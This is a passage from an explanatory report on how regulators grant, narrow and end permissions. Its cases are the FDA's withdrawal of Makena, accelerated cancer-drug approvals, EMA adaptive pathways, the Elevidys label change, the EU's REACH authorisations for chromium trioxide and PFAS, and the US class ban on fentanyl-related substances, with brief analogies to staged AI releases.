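By then both sides agreed that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit. Covis Pharma, which had bought Makena's previous owner, argued that the trial had enrolled the wrong women. Among the 1,708 women in the trial, Covis had found 87 at higher risk in whom the drug seemed to work, and it asked to keep selling Makena for women like them while it ran another trial. Covis had found this benefit using an outcome measure that it chose after seeing the data. FDA staff repeated one of the company's analyses on the original trial and did not get the same result.

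Covis also warned that pharmacies would mix their own versions of the drug under looser quality rules, and that withdrawal would hurt Black women most, since they are more likely to give birth prematurely. Most of the women in PROLONG were white, but FDA staff found no sign that the drug worked better for Black women even in the original, American trial. Covis pointed to two earlier drugs, Proamatine and Iressa, which the FDA had left on sale after their confirmatory trials failed.

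The committee voted 15 to 0 that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit. By 13 to 1, with one abstention, it found that the evidence as a whole did not show that Makena worked, and by 14 to 1 it advised against leaving the drug on sale during a new trial. The member who abstained pointed out that nobody had shown that Makena did not work, either. Another member thought the two trials together had put everyone "back to square zero".

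That uncertainty counts against the company under US drug law, which requires it to show that its drug works. But the company could keep selling Makena until the FDA made its final decision, so it benefited from each month of argument over documents. Many doctors stopped prescribing the drug before the FDA decided, and Covis reported that use of the treatment had fallen by 45% since the results came out. The remaining patients were still taking a drug with known risks, including blood clots, and no demonstrated benefit.

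On 6 April 2023 the FDA withdrew Makena and its generic copies. According to Fortune (2023), this was the first time the agency had formally forced a drug it had approved on early data off the market. Companies had withdrawn earlier drugs themselves once the FDA made clear that it intended to remove them. The threat of withdrawal is often enough, but when a company refuses, as Covis did, the FDA has to go through the whole procedure.

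### How often the benefit is real

Cancer drugs made up more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020, so most of the evidence on the scheme concerns them. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 accelerated approvals that the FDA granted between 2013 and 2017, each for one drug in one kind of cancer. After at least five years, companies had shown that the drug helped patients live longer or better in 20 cases (43%). Trials had shown no such benefit in 19 cases, and the answer was still pending in the other seven.

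The FDA's decisions did not follow these results closely. It gave regular approval to 29 of the 46, at least nine of them without evidence of longer or better life. In a larger set of 48 conversions to regular approval, about 60% did not rest on evidence of longer survival, and the FDA mostly relied on substitute measures again. A confirmatory trial that repeats the original kind of measurement cannot show whether that measurement was a good substitute.

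Over the period that Liu and colleagues studied, the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, according to *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, a report by the American Association for Cancer Research. Over the same period, the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6, so patients and doctors waited longer for confirmation that effective drugs worked.

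Patients who get an effective drug early gain time they would otherwise have lost, a benefit that a count of failed drugs leaves out. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, received cancer drugs under accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and 2020. About 45% of them took a drug for a use in which it lengthened life, and together they gained some 76,000 years. Another 17%, about 30,000 people, took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

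Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of the gain. These figures come from a model that extrapolates from published trials, and when a prescription could have been for several uses, Naci and colleagues assigned it to one in which the drug lengthened life. Their estimate of the benefit may therefore be too high. The case for early approval is still reasonable, because nobody could have been sure in advance which three approvals would matter most, and a regulator that waited for full evidence on all 90 would have delayed those three as well. The case is much weaker if the drugs that fail stay on sale for years.

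Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. An FDA spokesperson quoted by Medical Xpress (2024) said the new law lets the agency withdraw drugs approved this way more quickly. The law did not apply to Makena because the FDA had already started the withdrawal. It also lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a 2025 study of cancer drugs, found that confirmatory trials finished sooner when companies had started them before approval.

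That rule would not have saved much time with Makena. PROLONG enrolled its first patient in November 2009, fifteen months before approval, and still took almost nine years. A quicker withdrawal procedure would have helped more, since little new evidence about the drug emerged in the two and a half years between the FDA's proposal to withdraw it and the final decision.

### Adaptive licensing: a small first group

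Hans-Georg Eichler, the senior medical officer of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, proposed a more gradual approval process with several colleagues in *Adaptive licensing* (2012). They objected that regulators make a single yes-or-no decision, after which everyone presumes that an experimental treatment is safe and effective. They wanted regulators to admit they were still uncertain and to decide in steps, with new data before each decision.

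The EMA tested the idea between 2014 and 2016 under the name "adaptive pathways". Under the procedure described in EMA's *Adaptive pathways*, regulators first authorise a medicine for a small group of patients likely to benefit most. The company agrees beforehand to a plan for collecting further evidence, and the plan becomes legally binding once the medicine is authorised.

The EU already had some elements of adaptive pathways. Since 2006 it has granted conditional authorisations, which expire after a year unless the company renews them. But Tomas Salmonson, who chaired the EMA's main committee on medicines, said that many companies asked for one only once it was clear they would not get a standard authorisation. The EMA's *Adaptive Pathways Workshop*, a report on a December 2016 meeting, records his explanation. Under adaptive pathways, companies would plan earlier, while they could still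 design their trials around the plan.

European regulators had also used later evidence to widen a drug's approval. They had authorised Soliris, a drug for a rare blood disease, for patients who had needed transfusions. In 2015 they extended the approval to patients who had not needed them, using data from a registry of people with the disease.

Companies submitted 62 medicines to the pilot. The EMA chose 18 for detailed discussion, and six of these received formal joint advice from the EMA and the bodies that assess whether new medicines are worth paying for. The EMA told most of the other companies to develop their medicines in the usual way. The pilot showed that regulators, companies and these bodies could agree on a plan, but it ended before any of the medicines had been authorised, so it could not show whether a company would keep to its plan or whether regulators would narrow an authorisation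 if the evidence turned out badly.

Davis, Lexchin and colleagues argued in *"Adaptive pathways" to drug authorisation* (*BMJ*, 2016) that the adaptive pathways scheme would lower standards while promising to make up for it later. Nearly half of the drugs that succeed in mid-stage trials fail in the large final ones, so approving drugs after the mid-stage trials would let through many that were unsafe or useless. The promised studies also tend to be late. Davis and colleagues cite research on conditionally approved drugs in the EU, in which the median confirmatory study took four years and half of the studies finished only after substantial delays. The EMA approved bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug, in 2014, although patients who took it in a trial had died at five times the rate of those who did not. It gave the company until 2022 to report on the drug's long-term effect on deaths.

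They also doubted that regulators could reverse their decisions. Doctors are slow to abandon treatments that trials have discredited, and they often prescribe drugs for uses the regulator has warned against. If the first group is larger than planned, the scheme loses its main protection.

The EMA had answered an earlier version of these criticisms two months before, in a letter called *Adaptive pathways* (2016). Its recipients included four of the five people who wrote the *BMJ* article. The agency said that, as with any other medicine, the benefits would have to outweigh the risks for the patients for whom it authorised the drug. It admitted "disappointing experiences in the past" with restrictions that doctors ignored, but pointed to two recent cases in which planned restrictions had worked. It rejected the claim that companies do not carry out the studies they promise, citing research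 led by its own staff in which compliance was generally very good.

These findings on compliance may not conflict, since a company can finish a study years late and still have complied in the end. But the delay is what matters to patients taking the drug in the meantime, and the critics had the better evidence about delays. Their argument about drugs that fail after mid-stage trials was weaker, because the figure covers all drugs, while the EMA intended to select the most promising. The EMA had turned down most applicants, which suggests some care, but no medicine from the pilot had been authorised, so nobody could check how well it had chosen.

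Adaptive licensing is also worse at detecting hazardous uses than side effects. A small first group can reveal a common side effect, because side effects occur in people who take the drug as prescribed, but misuse depends on who has the drug and what they want from it. If the FDA had first allowed OxyContin only for closely supervised cancer patients, few of them would have crushed the tablets, and the evidence would have supported wider use. AI developers face the same difficulty when they release a model to selected users first.

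### Elevidys: narrowing a permission in months

Regulators can narrow an approval much faster than the FDA withdrew Makena. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the muscles, mostly in boys. The FDA approved it in 2023 for children aged four and five who could still walk, and in 2024 widened the approval to older patients and to those who could no longer walk.

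In June 2025 the FDA announced that two patients who could not walk had died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys. The manufacturer, Sarepta, said in July that it had agreed to the FDA's request for a boxed warning, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Approves New Safety Warning and Revised Indication for ELEVIDYS* (2025). The deaths also led to a halt in shipments, according to Myshko's *Sarepta adds boxed warning to Elevidys about risk of liver disease* (2025). On 14 November 2025 the FDA approved a new label limiting Elevidys to patients aged four and over who can walk. Doctors must now test patients' livers every week for three months after treatment, according to Epocrates' *FDA adds boxed warning to Elevidys, limits use to ambulatory DMD patients* (2025), and Sarepta must carry out a further study of liver injury.

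The FDA took five months to go from its public warning about Elevidys to the narrower label, compared with two and a half years from its proposal to withdraw Makena to the final decision. The evidence on Elevidys was easier to interpret. Both deaths came within two months of treatment, and liver failure is rare enough in children for doctors to suspect the drug. Doctors could not tell from a single patient that Makena had no benefit. Sarepta also had less reason to fight the FDA, because it could go on selling Elevidys for patients who can walk, while Makena's owner stood to lose the whole product.

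Speed matters a great deal with Elevidys because patients receive it as a single, irreversible infusion. A narrower label protects only people who have not yet been treated.

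## Chromium trioxide: permissions that expire under the EU chemicals law REACH

Makena stayed on sale while the FDA and the company argued about it. For its most dangerous industrial chemicals, the European Union tried to put the time pressure on companies instead. It sets a date after which nobody may use a given chemical without permission, and every permission has its own end date. The rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals).

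### From registration to restriction

A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The safety data it must supply depend mainly on the quantity.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Main data required |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties and, usually, short laboratory tests such as skin irritation |
| 10 to 100 | Also a four-week toxicity study and a report on the safety of each use |
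| 100 to 1,000 | Also a 90-day toxicity study and a study of harm to the unborn |
| 1,000 or more | Also a study of effects on fertility and offspring and, in some cases, a cancer study |

REACH uses tonnage as a proxy for exposure because the more of a substance companies sell, the more people are likely to come into contact with it. Regulators can measure tonnage before anyone knows whether the substance is harmful, so the tonnage bands work as thresholds set before release. For a similar reason, lawmakers later chose training computation as a threshold for AI models.

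Tonnage can be a poor guide to exposure. A factory may use a thousand tonnes of a chemical inside sealed equipment, while a few hundred kilograms of another, sprayed by hand, reach the lungs of everyone in the workshop. The bands also apply to each company separately, so ten importers who bring in nine tonnes each stay in the lowest band. REACH took some account of hazard when it phased in registration for chemicals already on the market. Companies had until 2018 to register the smallest quantities, but had to register known carcinogens by 2010, from one tonne upwards.

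In the next stage, evaluation, ECHA checks a share of the registration files for missing data, and national authorities examine substances they suspect of causing harm. Either check can lead to an order for new tests.

Some substances then go on a list of "substances of very high concern". The article *Substances to be included in Annex XIV* (2020) lists the criteria, which include causing cancer and damaging genes. The criteria cover a substance's properties, not its uses, so a harmless chemical would not qualify if somebody found a dangerous use for it. Once a substance is on the list, suppliers must tell business customers, and any consumer who asks, if a product contains more than 0.1% of it.

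The EU can then control a chemical in two ways. Under a restriction, it bans or limits particular uses after the authorities have shown an unacceptable risk. Under authorisation, it bans every use from a set date, and a company that wants to continue must justify its own use.

### How the sunset date works

When the European Commission puts a substance on the authorisation list, it sets a sunset date. After that date, nobody may use the substance, or sell it for a use, unless the Commission has authorised that use. Companies must apply at least 18 months before the sunset date. To get an authorisation, they must show either that they adequately control the risk, or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

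Authorisations are also temporary. Each has a review period and lapses unless the holder submits a new report at least 18 months before that period ends, according to REACHOnline's *Review of authorisations*. The American ban on fentanyl-like drugs also had an expiry date, but it ended a restriction rather than a permission.

This design works well against hazardous uses that nobody has foreseen, because an authorisation covers only the uses it describes and any other use is illegal by default. An FDA approval is much looser, since doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes.

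If a company applies in time and the Commission has not decided by the sunset date, REACH lets the company and its customers carry on until it decides. Without this exception, a slow regulator could close down a business that had met every legal requirement. But it also means that applicants lose nothing when a decision is late.

### One application for 1,590 plating sites

Platers dissolve chromium trioxide in a bath, hang metal parts in it and pass an electric current through, which leaves a hard layer of chromium on the parts. The finished layer is harmless, but the bath can give off a mist containing hexavalent chromium, or chromium(VI), which causes lung cancer. The amount a worker breathes in depends on how the workshop is run.

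The Commission put chromium trioxide on the authorisation list in April 2013, with a sunset date of 21 September 2017. In 2015 the German chemicals company Lanxess and several other firms applied together for six broad uses. The largest was functional chrome plating, which gives parts properties such as hardness and wear resistance. The applicants estimated that it took place at up to 1,590 sites in the EU. Two other uses were surface treatment for aerospace, at up to 374 sites, and surface treatment for industries such as construction and car-making, at up to 515.

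Two ECHA committees published opinions on the application in September 2016. The Committee for Risk Assessment found that the applicants had not clearly linked their exposure figures to the conditions in which people worked. Exposure varies between plating sites because they differ in layout, part size, automation and whether there is extraction at the bath. The Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis supported the application. It found that the cost of lost jobs clearly exceeded a worst-case estimate of the damage to health. It also concluded that there was no suitable alternative overall, but the uses were so broad that it could not rule out alternatives for some of them.

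REACH gives the Commission three months from receiving such opinions to draft a decision. Member states did not back the draft until February 2019 (EU Reporter, *Commission imposes strict conditions over the use of hazardous chemicals*). The next month, the European Parliament objected that the applicants had supplied too little information and described their uses too vaguely. The Commission removed decorative plating from the draft and authorised the other five uses on 18 December 2020, more than three years after the sunset date.

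For the three plating and surface-treatment uses, the authorisation allowed platers to use chromium trioxide only if they needed at least one "key functionality" it provided, such as hardness or corrosion resistance, and explained why to ECHA. The companies that held the authorisation had to work out safe procedures for each task, and their customers had to monitor exposure and send in the results. The Parliament took the Commission to court over the authorisation.

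### Why the Court annulled the permission

On 20 April 2023 the EU Court of Justice annulled the authorisation for functional plating, both kinds of surface treatment, and mixing chemicals for these uses. The court gave two reasons in its judgment in Case C-144/21, which the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023) reprints with a commentary.

The first was the exposure data, which for functional plating came from 23 companies in seven countries, less than 2% of the companies involved. The Commission argued that nobody could expect measurements from more than 1,500 sites. The Court agreed that a supplier could apply for its whole supply chain without data from every site, but it said the data had to be representative, and these were not. It also refused to lower the burden of proof for broader applications, because the broadest would then need the least evidence. The same problem arises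 with an AI model, whose developer can test only a few of the uses it wants to allow.

The Commission also relied on the conditions of the authorisation, arguing that REACH rests on continuous improvement and that monitoring would supply better data over time. The Court replied that conditions might reduce workers' exposure but could not make up for a gap in the risk assessment on the day of the decision. This reasoning rules out much of adaptive licensing for the most dangerous chemicals. The Commission may not authorise a listed carcinogen on weak exposure data and ask for better data afterwards, as the FDA may do when it approves a drug on early evidence and waits for the confirmatory trial.

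The second reason was that the Commission had not established that there were no alternatives. Its list of key functionalities appeared to cover everything chromium trioxide does in those uses, and it set no required levels, such as how hard a part must be. In practice the platers would have decided for themselves whether they needed the chemical, and the Court said that this decision belonged to the Commission.

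The Commission warned that assessing each product separately could take thousands or millions of assessments and delay the listing of other dangerous substances. Companies might then switch to chemicals that regulators knew less about. The Court answered that ECHA's limited capacity may reduce the number of substances on the list but not the care taken over each one. The Court had the better argument on what the law requires, but the Commission turned out in the following years to be right about the workload.

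ClientEarth's *Judgment of the EU Court requires change of approach to chemical authorisation*, an open letter from two campaign groups, called the annulled permission "the tip of the iceberg". This claim has some support. Sweden had already won a similar case over another carcinogen, and after the judgment the Commission checked its pending applications and found 12 that did not adequately justify the need for the chemical.

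### What the deadline achieved

The judgment left workers with less protection for a time. The Court kept the annulled authorisation in force for up to one more year because platers covered by the original application could otherwise have used chromium trioxide without following its conditions until the Commission made a new decision. The Commission did not replace the authorisation in that time. The conditions stopped applying on 20 April 2024 and the platers could carry on, according to the European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025).

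| Date | What happened | Authorisation conditions on platers covered by the 2015 application |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Commission lists chromium trioxide | None |
| 2015 | Lanxess and others apply | None |
| September 2017 | Sunset date passes | None |
| December 2020 | Commission grants the authorisation | In force |
| April 2023 | Court annuls most of it | In force for one more year |
| April 2024 | The extra year ends | None |

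General workplace law applied throughout, and in December 2017, three months after the sunset date, the EU adopted a binding limit on workers' exposure to chromium(VI). But the special conditions were in force for only three years and four months, and their only legal basis was a permission that the Court found unlawful. REACH could avoid this by requiring applicants to follow the safety measures in their own application while they wait for a decision.

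The sunset date forced companies that wanted to keep using chromium trioxide to apply for permission, say what they used it for and look for alternatives. Any use that nobody had applied for became illegal in September 2017. It is hard to know how many platers gave up the chemical as a result, because those who stopped did not have to apply.

The end date on the permission also worked in one case. The Court's judgment did not affect the authorisation for treating tin-plated steel, which expired in September 2024 without anyone asking to renew it. Individual companies that had relied on it applied for their own authorisations, and the Commission granted them.

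Permissions have become much narrower since the joint application. In April 2026, for example, the European Commission (2026) authorised one French company to use chromium trioxide on small plastic items for the cosmetics sector until July 2030. A permission like this is easier to check against the evidence and to enforce. But it covers only one company, and the Commission said in 2025 that there had been far more applications than the system could handle.

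The Commission responded by asking ECHA to prepare a restriction. According to Freyr Solutions' *European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) Advances REACH Restriction Proposal for Certain Chromium(VI) Substances*, it did so because applications had far exceeded expectations. ECHA's proposal would ban chromium(VI) substances except in listed uses, where companies would have to keep workers' exposure and emissions below set limits. Those companies would no longer need an authorisation or have to show that they had no alternative, and the regular review of each permission would end.

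ECHA took comments on the proposal from June to December 2025. Its socio-economic committee then agreed a draft opinion covering thirteen compounds and consulted on it until 17 August 2026, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium* (2026). The Commission and member states will make the final decision, more than thirteen years after the chemical went on the authorisation list.

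### When somebody finds a new use

Most chemicals are never added to the authorisation list, and for these REACH relies on reporting. The manufacturer assesses uses of the chemical, describes in a safety report how to handle it safely in each, and passes these instructions down the supply chain. A factory that buys the chemical is a "downstream user" and must check that its use fits the instructions.

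If a factory's use is not covered by its supplier's safety assessment, the factory can ask the supplier to assess it. The supplier may refuse to support the use on safety grounds. The factory can also change its process, or do its own assessment and report the use to ECHA. A factory that uses less than a tonne of the substance a year may skip the assessment but must still report the use. In none of these cases does the factory have to wait for ECHA's approval.

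Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA can issue a "significant new use rule" for a chemical after considering how far a new use would change the amount, kind and duration of people's exposure. A company that wants to make, import or process the chemical for a use named in the rule must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts. Since Congress amended the act in 2016, the company may not start until the EPA has reached a decision on the risk, which can take longer than 90 days.

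In January 2024 the EPA issued a rule on 329 PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a family of very long-lasting chemicals found in products from non-stick pans to fire-fighting foam. No company had made, imported or processed these 329 in the United States since 2006. The rule treats any return to the market as a significant new use, so the EPA did not have to predict how companies might use them.

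The EPA could word the rule so broadly because nobody was using the chemicals. When a chemical has many customers, the agency has to define which uses count as new before those uses begin, because it cannot treat an existing use as new. Without a rule, a company may put an existing chemical to a new use without telling the agency.

The American system is stronger where a rule exists, because officials see the evidence before anyone is exposed. The European duty to report covers far more chemicals but only gives ECHA information. Neither system would catch a misuse like people crushing OxyContin, because the duties in both fall on businesses. REACH's definition of a downstream user excludes consumers.

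### Restricting PFAS as a group

Companies that lose one chemical often replace it with a close relative that may be just as harmful but that regulators have not yet studied. After regulators acted against PFOA, a PFAS used to make non-stick coatings, one large producer switched to GenX, a related chemical. In 2019 ECHA added GenX to its list of substances of very high concern as well. To prevent similar substitutions, ECHA widened the chromium proposal in 2024 to include substances such as barium chromate.

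Regulators cannot keep up with PFAS one at a time. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) reports that there are about 10,000 PFAS, that companies make and use more than 1,400 of them, and that many are still unregulated. In January 2023 Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden therefore proposed restricting the whole group, according to Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026).

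The proposal defines PFAS by their structure. With a few exceptions, it covers any substance with at least one carbon atom of a certain type that is fully bonded to fluorine, so a newly invented PFAS would already be restricted. This addresses companies replacing one PFAS with another, though they could still switch to a harmful chemical outside the group.

The main objection is that a group ban also covers chemicals whose individual risks nobody has shown. The five countries answer that PFAS, or the substances they break down into, last so long in the environment that any harm would be very difficult to reverse. This is a reasonable basis for precaution, since waiting for proof on each chemical would let all of them build up. The argument is weaker for uses that are hard to replace, such as some medical devices. The original proposal gave most uses 18 months to end and allowed some a further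 five or twelve years, so these exemptions would have sunset dates too.

ECHA's risk committee backed an EU-wide PFAS restriction in its final opinion of 2 March 2026 and considered the existing rules insufficient (CMS, *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, 2026). The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal process began (Blue Frog Scientific, *Universal PFAS Restriction*, 2026). The Commission must now draft the restriction, and the legislation is expected in early 2027 (Boursorama, *Polluants éternels*, 2026). Enforcement may also be a problem, because the auditors found that a third of member states carry out no checks on existing PFAS restrictions under chemicals law.

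The Commission has also been trying to revise REACH. It announced a revision in 2020 and planned to propose it by the end of 2022, but postponed the proposal several times. In September 2025 its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the analysis behind new laws, gave the plan a negative opinion, after which the Commission missed a later target of the end of that year. The chromium and PFAS restrictions are going through the procedures of the 2006 law.

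## Fentanyl-like drugs: a temporary ban on variants not yet made

Since February 2018 the United States has banned fentanyl-related drugs as a group defined by chemical structure, as the EU now proposes to do with PFAS. The original ban had an end date, so Congress had to keep deciding whether to renew it. Supporters of sunset clauses say an end date forces lawmakers to review a rule, and the fentanyl ban is a good test of that claim.

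Fentanyl is an opioid 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. Doctors prescribe it for severe pain, but criminal groups also make and sell it, along with variants whose molecules differ slightly. American law sorts dangerous drugs into five lists, called schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs such as heroin that have no accepted medical use, and people may handle these legally only for approved research. Fentanyl is in Schedule II, which allows prescriptions.

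### One variant at a time

The DEA can take years to permanently add a drug to a list, because health officials must first assess it against eight factors, including its effects on the body and its potential for abuse. In 1984 Congress created a faster, temporary power. According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2025), the DEA gives 30 days' notice and considers only three factors: how people abuse the drug, how widely they do so, and the risk to public health. It can then put the drug in Schedule I for two years, or for three if it has started the permanent procedure. Courts cannot review the temporary order.

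From 2015 the DEA issued eight such orders, covering 17 fentanyl variants. Each time, manufacturers abroad altered the molecule slightly and sold a version not on the list, as the agency admitted in *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2018). DEA officials told Congress's auditors that banning one variant usually took more than a year, and that more variants appeared in the meantime. The agency identified 26 new ones between the start of 2016 and January 2018.

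Selling an unlisted variant was often already a crime. A 1986 law treats a drug as a Schedule I substance if it closely resembles a listed one and the seller intends people to consume it. But the prosecutor has to prove to a jury that the drug resembles the listed one in both structure and effect. Prosecutors told the auditors that trials became a "battle of the experts", and that two juries might disagree about whether the same substance was similar enough for a conviction.

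### Banning a family by its structure

On 6 February 2018 the DEA banned a whole class of "fentanyl-related substances" for two years. The order lists five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, such as replacing one of its rings with a different ring or attaching a fluorine atom at certain places. The class includes any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of these changes, unless the DEA has already listed it separately. It contains thousands of substances, most of which nobody has made. The DEA said it could not name them all, but it expected them to act like fentanyl because substances with similar structures usually have similar effects.

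A drug's structure is an imperfect guide to its effects, as the DEA had learned. In 1985 it temporarily banned two fentanyl variants because of their structure, and in 1986 it lifted the bans after finding no evidence that people would abuse them. Small changes in structure can also make a drug far stronger. Carfentanil differs from fentanyl by only six atoms and is about 100 times as potent.

GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) describes a disagreement within the government about how to define the class. Health officials said that requiring an opioid effect as well as a particular chemical structure would avoid banning harmless substances. Congress had used both structure and effect to define synthetic cannabis in 2012. DEA officials replied that under such a definition, nobody would know whether a new substance was illegal until someone had tested it. The DEA's definition, which uses structure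 alone, is better for catching new variants quickly because a laboratory only has to identify the molecule.

The ban covers some useful drugs along with the dangerous ones. By 2021 the DEA had listed 31 variants by name that would otherwise have been in the class, and five of these had medical uses. One was remifentanil, a painkiller used in surgery. If nobody had developed it before 2018, it would have gone straight into Schedule I. By March 2021 health officials had evaluated 15 substances in the class and found that all were opioids with a high potential for abuse. But the DEA had chosen these from drugs that police had seized, so the result is weak evidence about the thousands of variants that nobody has sold.

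### Ten extensions

The DEA could not make the class ban permanent without an eight-factor evaluation from the health department. It asked for one in February 2020, the month the ban was due to end. Health officials doubted they could evaluate thousands of substances at once and had not finished by March 2021. Without the evaluation, only Congress could keep the ban in place.

| Date | What happened | New end date |
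|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | DEA bans the class | February 2020 |
| February 2020 | Congress extends the ban on the day it would have ended, and orders a GAO study | May 2021 |
| April 2021 | GAO reports, 24 days before the ban would end | No change |
| May 2021 to March 2025 | Congress extends the ban nine more times | September 2025 |
| July 2025 | Congress makes the ban permanent | None |

The 2020 extension, the *Temporary Reauthorization and Study of the Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl Analogues Act*, set a new end date for the ban and ordered a study of it. GAO's report gave Congress three options: let the ban end, make it permanent as it stood, or make it permanent with changes. Congress instead postponed the decision for four more years. The tenth extension, in March 2025, was one section of a law to fund the government.

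The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* made the ban permanent. It became law on 16 July 2025, eleven weeks before the last extension of the temporary ban was due to expire. The DEA had originally imposed the temporary ban for two years, but by then it had lasted almost seven and a half.

### What the evidence showed about deterrence

GAO found that in 2016 and 2017 forensic laboratories reported 7,058 encounters with fentanyl variants that the DEA had not yet banned by name, compared with 787 in 2018 and 2019. This 89% fall overstates the decline because the DEA had banned 11 variants by name shortly before the class order, which took them out of the count. Laboratories reported those 11 a further 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. Adding them back gives a total of 5,852, so on this rough comparison the fall was about 17%.

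The figures for new variants are better evidence that the ban deterred manufacturers. The DEA identified 12 in the two and a half years after the order, compared with 26 in the two years before it. The later ones were also much rarer. Acryl fentanyl, an older variant, appeared in more than four times as many laboratory reports in 2016 and 2017 as all 12 later variants combined.

GAO did not try to establish what caused these changes. China, then a main source of the variants, introduced its own class ban in May 2019. American customs officers seized fentanyl or its variants arriving from China 352 times in fiscal year 2018, but 10 times in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020. Over the same period, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. Customs records do not separate fentanyl from its variants, but the figures suggest that much of the trade changed routes.

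Opponents pointed to the number of deaths. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, said that the order had failed to reduce deaths from synthetic opioids or trafficking in the banned variants. Human Rights Watch (2021) published figures showing that deaths involving fentanyl and its variants rose by at least half in 17 states between June 2019 and May 2020, while the ban was in force. These figures are weak evidence against the ban because it did not cover fentanyl itself. In 2018, health officials found that deaths involving fentanyl were rising while deaths involving its variants were falling. The ban may have discouraged new variants without saving many lives, because traffickers could keep selling ordinary fentanyl.

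### Research and prison sentences

GAO also examined the effect on research. The DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study substances in the class, taking a median of 56 days once an application was complete, and its officials saw no obstacle. Research organisations said that scientists also need approval from their state and university, which can bring the total to more than a year, and that junior researchers and small institutions choose other subjects. The approval rate doesn't measure this deterrent effect, because it leaves out everyone who never applied. Researchers also described a circular problem, in which the government needs evidence before it will move a drug out of Schedule I, but Schedule I makes that evidence harder to collect.

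Prosecutors wanted the class ban because it meant they no longer had to prove that each variant acted like fentanyl. Defence lawyers and civil rights groups objected that, without that proof, a court could convict someone over a substance with no harmful effect. They also warned that people caught with trace amounts could receive long mandatory sentences. A 2021 letter to Congress, Human Rights Watch's *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances*, argued that the ban would increase pretrial detention and racial disparities in prisons. Federal public defenders added that harmful variants were already illegal under the 1986 law.

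Prosecutors had used the class ban in only eight cases by December 2020. This could mean either that the ban had deterred manufacturers, as supporters could argue, or that it was unnecessary, as opponents could. Later data might have helped to settle this, but little was available. In June 2025, after all ten extensions, the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025) could give the number of people sentenced under the class ban only for 2019 (two) and 2020 (one). Its figures for later years cover fentanyl variants as a whole, for which 348 people were sentenced in 2024, compared with 3,639 for fentanyl. It suggested that Congress consider requiring agencies to record class-ban cases separately.

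In September 2019 a group of government agencies recommended a permanent ban with simpler rules for research and a quicker way to release substances that turned out to be harmless. Under its plan, health officials would assess four factors instead of eight, and the DEA would have 90 days to act on a finding that a substance had no potential for abuse. The 2025 act adopted simpler research rules. A scientist who already has permission to study Schedule I or II drugs can start a government-funded project on a new one 30 days after notifying the authorities. But the act has no quicker way to release harmless substances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), and it expressly applies mandatory minimum sentences to some offences involving the class.

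The lack of a release procedure matters more now that the ban is permanent. The 1986 decision to release two variants took only about a year because the DEA had banned them temporarily. Now health officials must complete a full evaluation of a substance before the DEA can release it.

### Nitazenes

A ban based on resemblance to fentanyl does not cover opioids with a different structure, such as nitazenes, some of which are stronger than fentanyl. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) received its first report of a new nitazene in 2019, the year China banned the fentanyl class. By February 2026 it had reports of 34 new nitazenes from at least 37 countries, according to UNODC's *Increasing nitazene and orphine analogues (synthetic opioids)* (2026). Twenty-nine countries reported nitazenes on their markets in 2024, and 18 reported fentanyl variants (UNODC's *Emerging threats*).

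The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the class bans pushed some manufacturers towards nitazenes. In the United States the shift has been small. DEA (2025) reports that its laboratories had analysed 1,048 exhibits containing nitazenes since January 2020, compared with about 60,000 containing fentanyl. American traffickers had little need for a substitute while they could get fentanyl.

Governments have started to ban nitazenes as a whole family, as they did with fentanyl-like drugs. China banned certain nitazenes by name in 2024, found people using new substitutes, and banned the whole family from July 2025, according to China Daily, a state newspaper. In July 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a bill to put all nitazenes in Schedule I (Ripon Advance's *Three Latta measures pass Energy and Commerce Committee*, 2026). Another family, the orphines, is already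 spreading. After a class ban, manufacturers have to find a new family instead of changing a few atoms. This is harder, but they have done it within a few years.

### When an end date leads to a review

The fentanyl record only partly supports the claim about sunset clauses. The first end date prompted Congress to order a serious study, but the later ones mostly prompted extensions. Congress could renew the ban in a sentence, without showing that it worked, and few legislators would have wanted voters to think they had legalised a form of fentanyl. The end dates kept the ban on the agenda and may have helped people who wanted to make research easier win the changes they sought. But Congress took almost six years to act on some of the main proposals, which were ready in 2019.

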